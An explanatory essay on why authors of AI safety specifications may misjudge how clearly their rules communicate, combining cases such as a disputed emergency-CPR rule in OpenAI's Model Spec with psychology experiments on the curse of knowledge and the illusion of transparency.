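# Why alignment experts misjudge how clearly their safety specifications communicate

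## What it means to misjudge the clarity of a safety specification

Companies that build AI systems write down how they want those systems to behave. Some of these documents are long public charters, and others are a few lines telling a reviewer what to flag. A safety specification is any written text meant to establish how an AI system should behave or be judged. The people who write one know what they meant, but their readers, who may be people or language models, have only the words. Decades of experiments with other kinds of messages have found that people who know what a message means overestimate how well others will understand it. The question here is whether people who write safety specifications do the same.

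### One rule, two readings

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule for emergencies. When the assistant notices that someone is in danger, it "should proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm". It should also avoid advice that could injure someone if wrong. It must not be "prescriptive about the solution"; it should admit that it lacks training, suggest precautions and keep to generic advice that is common knowledge. Neither users nor developers can override the rule.

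Suppose a user writes that her father has collapsed and is not breathing. One careful reader of the specification concludes that the assistant should explain how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), because little else will prevent the harm. Another notes that badly performed CPR can injure, and that step-by-step instructions are among the most prescriptive kinds of advice. This reader concludes that the assistant should disclaim expertise and tell her to call an ambulance.

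A very similar disagreement arose in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which audited 16 models against rules that developers had published. The researchers gave three language models the emergency rule, with examples of good and bad answers, and asked whether replies to a prompt about CPR violated it. All three said the replies did, because they explained how to perform CPR and included too few disclaimers. The researchers thought these verdicts were wrong because CPR does prevent imminent harm. In their view, the models had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. That is their interpretation of the rule, and OpenAI may have meant something else.

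The worked examples under the rule support both the three models' reading and the researchers'. For a gas leak, OpenAI approves a reply suggesting that the user "might consider leaving the area" and rejects one that lists concrete steps, including one involving the main gas valve, which favors the models' reading. The example of a stranger lingering outside the house favors the researchers' reading, because the approved reply starts a numbered list of steps to take immediately.

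The author of the rule cannot see the problem without knowing which emergency someone new to the discussion thinks of first. If the author had botched amateur advice in mind, the meaning of "prescriptive" will seem obvious, and rereading the sentence will only confirm it. The author can learn what readers think of first only from the readers themselves.

(The wording here dates from 27 October 2025, and Ahmed and colleagues had tested the same wording in an April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes do not mention this rule, though both updates included small unlisted edits.)

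### Who reads these texts

Safety specifications come in three main kinds. In a model spec, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a developer states how its models should behave. A rubric lists the criteria a human or machine grader uses to score a model's output. An oversight instruction specifies what an overseer should check, flag or escalate. The same text can serve as more than one kind. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, turned a model-spec rule into a rubric by giving it to graders.

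Training often applies a specification through a grader. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this works in Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. People write a list of principles. A copy of the model criticises draft answers using one randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the drafts. Later, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a random principle, and those preferences drive further training. If this model interprets a principle in a way its writers did not intend, the misreading can enter the training signal without anyone noticing.

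People read these documents too. Human raters apply rubrics, staff use model specs to settle product decisions, and the public reads them to find out whether some odd behaviour is deliberate. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the spec is primarily for human readers, including employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Yet in the October 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI intended only the overview mainly for human readers and described the rest as direct instructions to the model. The same sentence therefore has to work for a policymaker who can spend an afternoon reading and for a model in the middle of a conversation.

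OpenAI has also published its principles for writing the Spec. It says "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, so writers should name the places where rules conflict and say how to resolve them. For example, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule about warmth, and OpenAI resolves this by allowing politeness but not white lies. It also says examples should be few and close to a difficult boundary. The most relevant principle here is a test of whether a reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that "another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the lines", with some allowance for judgment at the margins.

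This test is sensible, and it brings in a second reader, which most authors don't do. How well it works depends largely on who that reader is. Dozens of OpenAI staff have contributed text to the Spec and any employee may comment on it, but colleagues who sat through the same arguments can fill a gap in the wording without noticing it. OpenAI also has outside checks. It collects public feedback, and it has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant partly to show whether models interpret the Spec as intended. It says it regularly revises the Spec because of ambiguities that lead different reasonable readers to different behaviour, so it evidently does find that some passages were less clear than it had supposed.

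Another limit of the test is that it compares readers with each other, not with what the author meant. The three graders in the CPR case easily recognised that the answers were outside the lines.

### Measuring the clarity gap

The clarity gap is the share of readers an author expects to understand the intended meaning, minus the share who do. To measure it, the author writes down a test case and the verdict the rule should produce, then predicts how many readers will reach that verdict. Naive readers, who have the text but none of the author's background or discussions, then judge the case. The author records the intended verdict before seeing their answers because an author who decides it afterwards can drift towards whatever most readers chose.

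Suppose 20 naive readers judge whether an answer complies with a rule. The rule's author expects 18 of them (90%) to reach the intended verdict, but only 11 (55%) do. The clarity gap is the difference, 35 percentage points. The table compares this case, rule C, with three other invented cases.

| Rule | Author expects | Readers who reach the intended verdict | Clarity gap | Pairs of readers who agree |
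|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 points | 81% |
| B | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 points | 48% |
| C | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 35 points | 48% |
| D | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 85 points | 90% |

Rule B is a poor rule, but its gap is zero because its author knows it is poor. The gap measures the author's judgment, not the quality of the prose. Nearly everyone misread rule D in the same way, so it has the highest agreement in the table and by far the worst gap. If Ahmed and colleagues are right about what OpenAI intended, the CPR verdicts are a real case of what happened with rule D.

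A reader's verdict can also match by luck. With only two options, guessing would produce a match about half the time, so the 55% for rule C is very weak evidence that readers understood the rule. A reliable measurement would use several cases per rule or ask readers to explain their verdicts.

Research on AI specifications rarely measures a clarity gap. It usually reports inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent graders give the same verdict, often corrected for chance. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Two graders agreed, on average, about 72% of the time. But the graders flagged around 40% of answers as problematic, and graders who flagged that many at random would agree on about 52%. The correction divides the 20 points of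 agreement beyond chance by the 48 points between chance and perfect agreement. The result, called kappa, is 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is moderate by convention. The calculation doesn't take into account what OpenAI meant or how many readers it expected to understand the spec.

### Ambiguity, conflict and non-compliance

When a model does something its developer did not want, the wording of the specification is only one possible cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that investigators have to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, and should not automatically blame the stated objective. When studying clarity, it helps to distinguish between ambiguous text, conflicting rules, and a reader that understood the rule but did not comply.

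A rule is ambiguous when it supports several reasonable readings. He and colleagues point out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational damage as well, and might switch between the two readings unpredictably. In a subtler case found by Zhang and colleagues, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model under test supplied one. One grader passed the answer because everything in it was true. Another failed it, reasoning that leaving out two established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both graders applied the same accuracy requirement, but its wording leaves unclear whether an omission can violate it.

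Rules can also conflict even when each is clear. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that has legitimate research uses but could also do damage. Helping may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume best intentions. OpenAI tells the assistant to default to inaction when its highest-ranking rules conflict. But if the two halves of the emergency rule are treated as separate principles, this default favours doing nothing for a man who is not breathing, which is almost certainly not what anyone meant. An author who already knows which rule ought to win may never notice that the text leaves the ranking out, and the conflict then adds to the clarity gap.

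Non-compliance is a separate problem, because better wording would not fix it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec: training lags behind revisions, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training covers every rare situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The company's 2025 text makes a similar distinction between misunderstanding and bad execution. An assistant that deletes every file when the user asks it to "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, while one that understands a medical question but gives the wrong dose has executed the task badly.

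To begin separating ambiguity, conflict and non-compliance, an investigator can ask readers what a rule requires in a given case before anyone acts on it. Answers that differ from what the author intended suggest ambiguity, and answers that name two incompatible duties suggest conflict. If a reader states the intended duty and then does something else, the problem is compliance. The method is imperfect with language models because a model's explanation of a rule may not match what drives its behaviour.

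*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested how adding detail to rules affects their ambiguity on r/AskReddit, a Reddit forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. The test used the same rules at three levels of detail. With only the rule titles, 18.2% of moderation decisions came out as ambiguous. One further layer of detail cut that to 8.8%, and the fullest text cut it to 7.4%. Ambiguity fell most for decisions to remove a post, from 32.0% to 10.2%, because a removal needs a specific rule to authorise it. The overall drop of 10.8 percentage points represents decisions whose answers were in the full rules but missing from the titles. A moderator who knows the full rules by heart could easily read the titles as complete.

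### Two ways for an author to be wrong

Psychologists have named two tendencies that could produce a clarity gap. The curse of knowledge, which economists have modeled formally, is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much of it others know or can infer. The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how visible one's own thoughts and intentions are to others.

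Suppose an author writing a safety specification has spent a month on cases of dangerous first-aid advice. If she assumes that readers know those cases or could guess at them, she is under the curse of knowledge. If she knows that readers have never heard of them but still feels that her sentence plainly conveys her worry about amateurs, she is under the illusion of transparency. A list of what readers don't know might help with the first mistake, but it would do little for the second, because she already knows what they don't know and believes her sentence makes up for it.

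In conversation, people tend to correct such errors quickly. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites evidence that speakers stop to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, but do so less when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. The paper opens with a hypothetical head of state who asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defence ministry. The head of state doesn't say whether the letter should prepare an action or order it, because the difference is obvious to them. The assistant picks the graver reading, and nothing in the exchange reveals that another was possible. Someone who writes a specification is in much the same position, and the reader may also apply the text months later and to many cases.

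Legislators also face this problem, but they leave debates and drafts for courts to consult. He et al. observe that Constitutional AI produces no comparable record. OpenAI does somewhat better because it publishes a changelog and includes commentary in the Spec, but a grader given only a single rule as its rubric gets neither.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that asked people who write safety specifications to predict how readers would understand them. A company may have run one without publishing it. *The Missing Layer* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, argues that turning human intent into checks a machine can run is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline, which may explain the lack of published experiments.

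The case that alignment experts misjudge their clarity therefore rests on an inference from two bodies of evidence. Laboratory experiments and studies of professionals compare what people expected to convey with what their audience understood, but those people were tapping out songs, sending messages or explaining things to patients, not writing specifications. Tests on model specs, rubrics and oversight instructions use the right documents and measure how readers' interpretations diverge, but nobody asked the authors to predict those interpretations. In the table's terms, these tests can show that a rule looks like B or C, but not which. Specification authors might be better calibrated than other writers because they revise in public and some of them run evaluations, or worse because they have spent longer thinking about what they mean than almost anyone who writes a message in a laboratory.

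## Theories of why knowing a meaning distorts the estimate

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) found that better-informed people misjudge what less-informed people will conclude, and gave a formula for the size of the error. Economic models of trade and bargaining had commonly assumed that better-informed people could predict this accurately, since they have all of the other person's information and only need to ignore what that person doesn't know. Psychologists have since disagreed about what causes the error, and their explanations lead to different advice for anyone who writes a safety specification.

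### A formula for the error

The formula describes an informed person who is estimating an uninformed person's forecast:

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

X is the quantity both people care about, such as a company's earnings. I₀ is what the uninformed person knows, and I₁ is what the informed person knows, which includes all of I₀ and something more. E(X | I₀) and E(X | I₁) are the best forecasts of X from each set of information. The left-hand side is the informed person's estimate of the uninformed person's forecast. The weight w measures the curse of knowledge, ranging from 0, where the informed person ignores her extra information, as probability theory requires, to 1, where she acts as if everyone knew what she knows.

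Suppose readers of a report on a company expect the company to earn $3.00 a share, and an insider knows the true figure is $4.00. If w is 0.6, the insider will think the readers expect $3.60.

To measure w, Camerer and colleagues first had 51 business students read short analysts' reports on eight real companies and predict each one's 1980 earnings. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and earned money if they guessed within 10% of the first group's average prediction.

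A report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, suggests how the error could arise. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report said that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents and would probably hurt less in 1980. To someone who knows the 1980 figure, this looks like a clear hint, because $3.37 plus 30 cents is almost exactly right. But the remark stands out only to a reader who already knows that earnings rose by about 30 cents. Someone rereading a caveat in a rule she wrote is in a similar position, because she already knows what she meant by it.

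The 32 students who made these guesses alone had a w of about 0.6, according to a summary in *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012). Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, but their bias was no smaller. Students who did not know the actual earnings guessed the first group's average without a consistent bias, so the extra knowledge probably caused the bias.

Camerer and colleagues also ran two markets, each with nine informed traders. The traders bought and sold assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone who priced them by the actual earnings stood to lose money. Trading cut the bias by about half, to a w of roughly 0.3, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The researchers attribute the reduction to less biased traders, who had some idea that they were less biased and traded a little more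 often. An author judging the clarity of her own rule has no such market to correct her bias.

### From forecasts to texts

The formula adapts easily to a text. Let X be whether a reader recovers the intended meaning, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The author knows the meaning, so her own value is 1. Among naive readers, the average is p, the share who understand. Substituting these values gives the share of readers the author expects to understand:

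expected share = w + (1 − w)p

Subtracting p gives the clarity gap:

clarity gap = w(1 − p)

Madarász uses the same expression, with a different letter in place of w, for a person's inflated estimate of the chance that someone else has her information. He treats the curse of knowledge and the illusion of transparency as cases of this mistake. An author with a w of 0.4 behaves as if 40% of her readers had attended the drafting meetings and were certain to understand. She correctly estimates the other readers' chance of understanding.

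If w stays the same, the author's overestimate is largest for the least clear rules, which are the ones that most need rewriting. At a w of 0.4, she overestimates by 4 percentage points for a rule that 90% of readers understand, and by 32 points for one that only 20% understand.

Rearranging the formula gives w = (expected share − p) / (1 − p), which lets us compare experiments. In a study that Madarász describes, people who tapped out the rhythm of a song expected listeners to identify it about 50% of the time, but listeners managed about 3%. The gap is 47 points, and w is 0.47 / 0.97, or about 0.48. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, by Lau, Geipel and colleagues, Mandarin speakers expected listeners to understand 70% of their ambiguous phrases, but listeners understood 44%. The gap is 26 points, and w is 0.26 / 0.56, or about 0.46. On this calculation, the curse of knowledge was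 hardly stronger in the tappers than in the speakers, and the tappers' gap was larger mainly because tapping conveys so little.

These values are illustrations, since neither study was designed to estimate w, and their closeness may be a coincidence. The calculation also ignores lucky guesses. The Mandarin listeners chose among four meanings, so a listener who understood nothing would be right a quarter of the time. Correcting for guessing leaves about 25% who understood. If the speakers had allowed for guessing in their predictions, the same correction applies to the predicted and actual rates, and w stays at 0.46. If they meant that 70% would understand without guessing, w rises to about 0.60.

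Lau and colleagues found that listeners also overestimated their own understanding, although nobody had told them what the speaker meant. Some of what the formula counts as a curse of knowledge may therefore be ordinary overconfidence.

*Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge* (Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a cursed author may write more as well as less. In the model, a company founder decides whether to pay for evidence about a project to be produced and shown to an investor. She wrongly thinks the investor may already know a fact that only she knows. If that fact determines the project's return, she sees less point in providing evidence and provides it less often. If the fact is only background needed to interpret the evidence, she overestimates how much the investor will learn from it and provides it more often. The extra evidence helps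 the investor, but less than she expects.

By analogy, a specification writer might leave out a rule's purpose because it seems obvious, then add several examples that are much harder to interpret without it. The same error can therefore produce long documents as well as short ones.

Readers may partly allow for an author's tendency to assume shared knowledge. In *The Biases of Others*, Madarász, Danz and Wang found that people project their own information onto others and expect others to do the same to them. A naive reader may well suspect that the author has taken something for granted, but she can't identify it from that suspicion alone.

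### Starting from one's own reading

The weight w describes where an estimate ends up. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed a process that would explain how it gets there. People start from their own view, adjust it a step to allow for what the other person doesn't know, and ask themselves whether the result is plausible. If it isn't, they adjust again. They stop at the first plausible answer, which tends to be too close to their own view.

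One of their demonstrations used a Queen song played backwards. Some students were first told that it supposedly contained a phrase about marijuana, and 88% of them then heard it. None of the students who weren't told heard the phrase. The informed students were asked how many uninformed students out of 100 would hear it. Their average answer was 44 if they were shaking their heads at the time and 55 if they were nodding. (The researchers expected nodding to make people accept an early answer. The overall pattern fitted this, but the difference between 44 and 55 was not significant on its own.) The informed students had clearly adjusted down from their own experience, but their estimates were still far above zero.

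If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should make their judgments more self-centred. Epley and colleagues tested this with 96 students and 12 short stories about a man named Tom. In one, Tom either loved or hated a comedy show, then left a friend a phone message saying in a flat voice that the comedian was hilarious. The recording was the same in both versions. The students knew Tom's real opinion and judged whether his friend, who didn't, would think he was being sarcastic.

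Students who had three seconds to answer said yes for 66% of the messages when Tom's experience had been bad and 28% when it had been good, even though the recordings were identical. Students who could take their time said yes for 50% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. The hurried students also took longer on average to say that the listener would disagree with their interpretation (1,013 milliseconds) than to say that he would share it (820 milliseconds). The theory predicts this delay if disagreement takes extra steps.

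Motivation had a similar effect. In another experiment, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi knowing which was which, then estimated what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The true figure was 50%, no better than guessing. Students with no incentive estimated 64.8%, and students competing for a $50 gift certificate estimated 54.4%.

This seems to conflict with Camerer and colleagues, who concluded that incentives do not reduce the curse of knowledge. But they paid all their students for accuracy and had no unpaid group for comparison. Their experiment shows that a large bias can survive payment, but not how much larger the bias would have been without it.

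The strongest evidence for stopping early comes from an experiment in which some students estimated how many of 100 people would take an email as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest numbers they found plausible. When the background information suggested sarcasm, the average estimate was 61%, near the bottom of the plausible range of 59% to 73%. When it suggested sincerity, the average estimate was 78%, at the top of the range of 64% to 78%. Epley and colleagues argue that if people simply gave their own view too much weight, the whole range would shift and the estimate would stay near its middle. The results therefore count against the formula as a description of how people think, though the formula can still summarise the size of their errors.

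### Losing the newcomer's evidence

In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2023) propose that people infer what others know from whatever clues they have, and that their own experience is a useful one. A person who struggles with a question when she first sees it learns something about how hard it is for other people. Once she has studied the answer, she no longer struggles with the question, so she loses that clue. This account puts less blame on a failure to set aside one's own view.

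They tested this on 131 students with 40 trivia questions. In each of three rounds, the students answered a question, saw the correct answer and estimated how many people would know it without studying. Over the three rounds, the students' own scores rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate rose from 53% to 57%. A separate group of novices had averaged 44%. The students also got slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

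As the students' own experience became less informative, their reliance on it fell faster than its value as a clue. A second experiment withheld the answers to half the questions. Average overestimation grew only for questions whose answers the students saw, but seeing an answer also helped them judge which questions were hard, probably because an obscure answer is a sign of difficulty.

In the last experiment, 352 students studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. Half then had to answer each question just before estimating what novices would know, which drew attention to their own knowledge. The other half made all their estimates before answering any questions. The second group relied less on their own experience (a weight of 0.48 versus 0.55), but they were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones (a correlation of 0.47 versus 0.48). Tullis and Feder conclude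 that the students lacked good clues about other people, so they had nothing better to use when they set aside their own experience.

The result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it first appears. The change in reliance was small, and both groups still relied on their own experience more than its value as a clue (about 0.35) justified, so a larger change might have helped. More importantly for specifications, the finding is about how well people rank questions by difficulty, while the clarity gap is about how far their estimates are too high. Tullis and Feder say their data cannot show what causes this second error.

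### Different causes, different remedies

If w were a stable trait, an author could correct for it. Someone with a w of 0.46 who expects 90% of readers to understand a rule would lower her estimate to (0.90 − 0.46) / 0.54, or about 81%. The experiments above suggest that the correction won't work with a single value of w.

| What others had to do | Expected | Actual | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
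| Name a tapped song | 50% | 3% | 0.48 |
| Identify the meaning of a spoken Mandarin phrase | 70% | 44% | 0.46 |
| Hear a phrase in a reversed song | 44–55% | 0% | 0.44–0.55 |
| Tell two colas apart, predictor offered no prize | 64.8% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Tell two colas apart, predictor offered a prize | 54.4% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Answer trivia, predictor has seen the answer once | 53% | 44% | 0.16 |
| Answer trivia, predictor has seen the answer three times | 57% | 44% | 0.23 |

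The implied w ranges from 0.09 to 0.55, and it changes with the prize and the amount of study. Madarász's model allows for this in principle, since people can project some information more strongly than other information. To find the right correction, an author would need to compare her past predictions with how readers understood the kind of text she writes. Even that might not teach her to predict better unaided, since feedback did little to help the students in the earnings experiment.

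Anchoring suggests easier remedies that don't require test readers. If authors stop at the first plausible number, they should do better with more time, a reason to be accurate and an instruction to keep adjusting. They could also write down the lowest and highest shares they find plausible and take the midpoint. In the email experiment, students' estimates differed by 17 points between the two backgrounds, but the midpoints of their plausible ranges differed by only 5 points.

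If Tullis and Feder are right, an author who thinks harder about her readers will learn little about which of her rules are unclear, because the effort gives her no new facts about those readers. She needs perspective-getting, such as asking readers what a rule requires, rather than perspective-taking, which is imagining their view. Their account also gives a reason to record newcomers' first reactions to a draft before anyone explains it to them, since those reactions are hard to recover later.

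Both accounts could be partly right, because an author can overestimate how clear her rules are on average and also fail to tell which ones are unclear. Suppose she has written five rules and expects 90% of readers to understand each of them, but the true shares are 95%, 90%, 85%, 75% and 30%, which average 75%. With more time and a good incentive, she might lower all five estimates to 75%, which would reduce her average clarity gap to zero. She still wouldn't know that most readers misunderstand the fifth rule.

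## Laboratory experiments comparing expected with actual understanding

Psychologists have measured something very close to a clarity gap in the laboratory, mostly with spoken messages.

### Tapped songs and forgotten idioms

The song-tapping experiment mentioned earlier comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Tappers chose from a list of 25 familiar songs, including "Happy Birthday to You", and expected listeners to identify the song about half the time.

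Accounts of Newton's thesis differ on whether listeners identified 3% or 2.5% of the songs. *Tappers and Listeners*, a fuller summary from The Pastor's Workshop, supports 2.5% because it also gives the number of songs tapped, 120. Listeners therefore named three songs, and 3% is probably a rounded figure. The thesis remains unpublished, and tapping removes the melody and the words, so the gap of more than 47 points between expected and actual understanding is a poor guide to what happens when people use sentences.

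Keysar and Bly used real English idioms so old that hardly anyone still knows them, such as "the goose hangs high" and "to lay out in lavender". *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay about this line of research, covers the goose idiom. Some participants learned that it means the future looks good, and others that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought that someone who had never heard the phrase would be more likely to choose the meaning the group had learned. The phrase can't naturally suggest both, so the researchers could tell that at least one group was wrong without asking anyone who was new to the phrase.

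Technical terms in a safety specification may work like these idioms. People in the field use "uplift" for help that makes someone more able to cause serious harm, for example by building a weapon. An author who has learned that meaning may think it is obvious from the word itself, but a newcomer could easily take "uplift" to mean encouragement.

### Speakers who had been warned

Keysar and Henly tested whole sentences in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). They recruited 40 pairs of people, mostly University of Chicago undergraduates, and gave each speaker 16 ambiguous sentences and a meaning to convey with each. Twelve had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", which leaves open who had the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses". The speaker read each sentence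 aloud, turned away to avoid seeing the listener's reaction, and judged whether the listener had understood.

Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time, according to the *Chicago Maroon*, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) reports that 80% of the speakers overestimated how often they were understood, so a few very confident people can't account for the gap.

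The researchers had told the speakers in advance that every sentence was ambiguous. Keysar's explanation, reported by Schonwlad in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, is that speakers thought their intonation had removed the ambiguity. This would explain why speakers overestimated more often when the grammar was ambiguous, where a well-placed pause can help, than when a single word was ambiguous, where it can't. If writers behave the same way, they may be most overconfident about the sentences they have worked hardest to clarify.

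Both news reports also state, apparently by mistake, that when speakers thought they had succeeded, listeners had misunderstood 46% of the time. Schonwlad also gives 12% as the rate of the opposite error, where a speaker thinks she has failed but the listener has understood. These figures fit the others only if the 46% is a share of the listeners' misunderstandings. Out of 100 sentences, listeners misunderstood 39 and understood 61. If speakers missed 46% of the misunderstandings (18 sentences) and recognised 88% of the successes (54 sentences), they would have claimed success for 72 sentences, as they did. On the newspapers' reading, speakers would have wrongly suspected failure for 22 of the 61 sentences that listeners understood, or 36% rather than 12%.

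When speakers thought they had succeeded, they were therefore wrong about a quarter of the time (18 out of 72), rather than nearly half. They had some sense of when they were unclear, but they noticed only just over half of their failures.

Listeners would not have been much help in finding the rest. They were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

### Overhearers who knew the meaning

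Keysar and Henly used 37 more people to test whether knowing the intended meaning is enough to make someone overestimate listeners' understanding, as the speakers had. They told these overhearers what each speaker was trying to convey, played them recordings of the sentences and asked what they thought the listener had understood. The overhearers estimated that listeners understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure of 61%.

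In this task, people overestimated when they were the ones communicating, but not when they only knew the meaning. Keysar suggests that speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less for judging the result. Speakers also know which cues they tried to give. A speaker who pauses after "man" hears a clear signal, while a listener may not notice the pause. Keysar compares this to the illusion of control, in which people prefer lottery tickets whose numbers they picked themselves.

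The control is limited because a group of 37 people might be too small to reveal a slight bias. The overhearers also differed from the speakers in more than one way, since they listened to recordings and had never been in the room. An average of 56% doesn't prove that knowing the meaning had no effect, because that knowledge may have raised the overhearers' estimates from an even lower starting point. Only a comparison with overhearers who did not know the meaning could rule that out.

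Other experiments have found the error in people who communicated nothing, so knowledge can distort a bystander's estimate in some tasks. Keysar and Bly's participants only learned an idiom. The students in Epley and colleagues' experiments heard a phrase in a reversed song or judged a phone message about a comedian, but they had not made the recordings. The difference may arise because anyone can find both readings of a sentence like the one about Angela, while an obsolete idiom has no obvious reading until somebody supplies one.

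People often check a specification by asking a colleague who already knows what the rule is for. Like the overhearers, she knows the intended meaning but did not write the sentence. These results give some reason to trust her over the author on how many of 20 newcomers will understand the rule. But reviewers are usually asked whether the rule is clear, and her answer to that is poor evidence of whether readers who don't know its purpose will understand it.

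Her forecast may be unreliable too. If she helped argue for the wording, she is closer to a speaker than to an overhearer. Skimming 30 rules before a deadline would make her more like Epley and colleagues' hurried students, whose judgments followed what they privately knew. She is also probably better at noticing ambiguous grammar than an unexplained technical term, if the contrast between the sentences and the idioms is real.

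### Tone in e-mail

In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley and two colleagues studied written messages, which can't convey tone of voice as speech does. In their first study, writers expected readers to recognise whether a message was sarcastic or serious 97% of the time, but readers did so 84% of the time. Only 12 people took part, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The writers expected about 3 failures in every 100 messages, but there were 16, a gap of 13 points. They had underestimated failures by a factor of about five. When a grader applies a rule to millions of answers, the number of failures matters more than the percentage of successes.

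The second study compared e-mail with voice recordings. Senders expected about 78% of their statements to come across in either medium. Listeners got roughly three-quarters of the recordings right, so the senders who used their voices were nearly correct. Readers got 56% of the e-mails right, which is close to what they would have achieved by guessing. The senders' expectations hardly changed when their voices were no longer available to carry the tone. In a third study, which added face-to-face communication and emotions such as anger and sadness, overconfidence was again greatest by e-mail. (Two further studies tested the cause of the error.)

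Lau and colleagues describe the usual explanation, that a writer who intends sarcasm "hears" it in her own words. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because the readers Kruger and colleagues tested also overestimated their own understanding, much like the Mandarin listeners.

Emphasis matters a great deal in a safety specification, though tone matters less than it does in a joke. An author who writes that an assistant "should generally avoid" something may hear the stress on "avoid", while a reader may put it on "generally".

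### Friends, spouses and strangers

Authors often try out a draft on people they know well. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested whether closeness makes people better at judging how well they communicate. Participants sat in a circle facing outward and took turns saying ten phrases to three listeners, one a friend or spouse and the other two strangers. Each phrase could express four things. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express irritation that someone was late or suspicion of an affair. The speaker then estimated how many phrases each listener had understood.

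The researchers ran this experiment with 60 students who came in pairs of friends, and then with 24 couples who had been married for an average of 14.4 years. Speakers overestimated their success more with friends and spouses than with strangers. They expected friends to understand them much better than strangers would, but friends did only slightly better, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also expected spouses to do better, but spouses did no better than strangers. Speakers rated their confidence in being understood at 6.27 out of 10 for spouses and 5.00 for strangers. Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence was related to accuracy.

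The researchers think people make less effort to consider another person's view when they assume it resembles their own. To test this in listeners, they had 96 students move objects around a grid on instructions from a friend or a stranger, who could not see some of the objects. When asked to move "the mouse", a listener should have moved the computer mouse that both people could see, not a toy mouse that only the listener could see. Listeners looked at the hidden object about equally often with friends (63%) and strangers (65%). But they grabbed it in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger, so they seem to have corrected their first impression less reliably with friends.

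Hawkins and Goodman, in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, criticize an influential series of similar listening tasks by Keysar and colleagues. They compared scripted speakers with unscripted ones and concluded that the scripted instructions were uncooperative. A helpful speaker who knew that some objects were out of sight would have said "the computer mouse", so listeners who expected helpful instructions were behaving sensibly. Savitsky and colleagues also scripted the key instructions. The objection could explain why so many listeners grabbed the toy mouse, but it doesn't easily explain why they did so more often with friends, unless people expect friends to be more precise. It also doesn't apply to the spoken-phrase experiments, because those measured the speakers' predictions.

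Savitsky and colleagues allow for an exception when two people know each other through one kind of work, like a chef and a sous-chef. Such pairs may understand each other very well within that work. Colleagues on an alignment team are probably like this. They may understand each other's drafts, but that isn't evidence that graders, contractors or the public will. When a draft covers subjects outside their shared work, such as medical emergencies, they could show the same bias as friends and spouses.

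### Listeners who did not know the language

Lau and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments on speakers' predictions and published their plan before collecting data. They adapted 12 of Savitsky and colleagues' phrases into Chinese and recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back. Speakers earned rewards for conveying the right meaning and listeners for identifying it. Speakers expected these listeners to identify the right meaning 70% of the time, but they did so only 44% of the time, which is the 26-point gap discussed earlier. Listeners overestimated even more, believing they had chosen the right meaning 85% of the time.

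The speakers also predicted that someone who knew no Chinese would identify the intended meaning from a recording 50% of the time. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who spoke no Chinese, with the phrases and possible meanings written in English. These listeners were right 35% of the time, somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because some intonation has similar meanings across languages. They thought they had been right 65% of the time.

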